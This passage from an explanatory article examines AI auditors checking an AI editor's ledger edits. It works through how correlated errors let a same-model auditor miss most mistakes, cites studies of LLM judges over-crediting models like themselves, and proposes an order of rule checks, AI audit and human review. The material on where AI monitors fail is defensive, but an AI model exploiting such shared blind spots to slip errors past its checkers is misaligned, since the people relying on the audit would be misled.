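Suppose the editor and the auditor each choose the wrong account in 100 of 1,000 edits. If their errors are independent, the auditor is wrong on 10 of the editor's 100 errors. If there are three equally likely wrong accounts, the two models choose the same one in a third of those cases, so the auditor misses about three errors. The next table compares this with two cases of correlated errors. The auditor is wrong on 100 edits in every row.

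| Relation between the errors | *c* | *s* | Errors missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 900 correct edits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 33% | 3 | 90 |
| Different models, often wrong on the same edits | 50% | 60% | 30 | 50 |
| Same model as the editor | 80% | 90% | 72 | 20 |

A reviewer who reads only the flagged edits wouldn't see the problem and might prefer the auditor that misses 72 errors. In the last row, 28 of that auditor's 48 flags are right (58%), compared with 97 of 187 (52%) when the errors are independent.

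Most of the values in the table are assumptions, but the 60% comes from data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, two models agreed on wrong answers more often when they had the same developer (by about 7 percentage points) or the same architecture (by 8 points). More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

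Kim and colleagues also used models to grade one another. A grader gave models weaker than itself too much credit, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company.

Using an auditor from another company may help less than hoped. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found much the same for two different kinds of judge, and running one after the other gained little. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), comparing two models' answers can't expose a shared error that is internally consistent, because there is no contradiction to find. A trial balance misses compensating errors for a similar reason.

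Giving the auditor different evidence is probably more useful than adding another model that reads the same file. If the editor worked from the treasurer's message, the auditor could work from the supplier's invoice and the bank statement. The auditor also shouldn't see the editor's explanation, which might lead it to the same wrong account.

### The order of rules and models

These results suggest the following order for a ledger with scanned receipts:

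1. A model transcribes the receipts, if ordinary text recognition reads them badly.
2. A program runs every fixed rule and records the failures, which no model can dismiss.
3. An AI auditor reads the edits that passed, looking only for errors the rules don't cover.
4. A person reviews the auditor's flags, along with a random sample of the edits it didn't flag.

The auditor's findings should work as soft checks. If the auditor keeps finding the same kind of error, someone should write a rule for it, as the malha researchers did with their four extra rules.

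The value of the third step depends on the auditor's false alarm rate. In the earlier example, 940 edits passed the checks and 40 of them were wrong. Suppose the auditor flags half of the wrong edits and 5% of the correct ones. A person then has 65 flagged edits to read, 20 of which are wrong. This takes 195 minutes at three minutes per edit. If the person read 65 edits chosen at random instead, about three would be wrong.

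If the auditor raised 14 false alarms for every correct finding, roughly the hybrid's ratio in malha, it would produce 300 flags for the same 20 errors. Reading them would take 15 hours, more time than the five reviewers have in a day. About 7% of the flagged edits would be wrong, not much higher than the 4.3% in a random sample.
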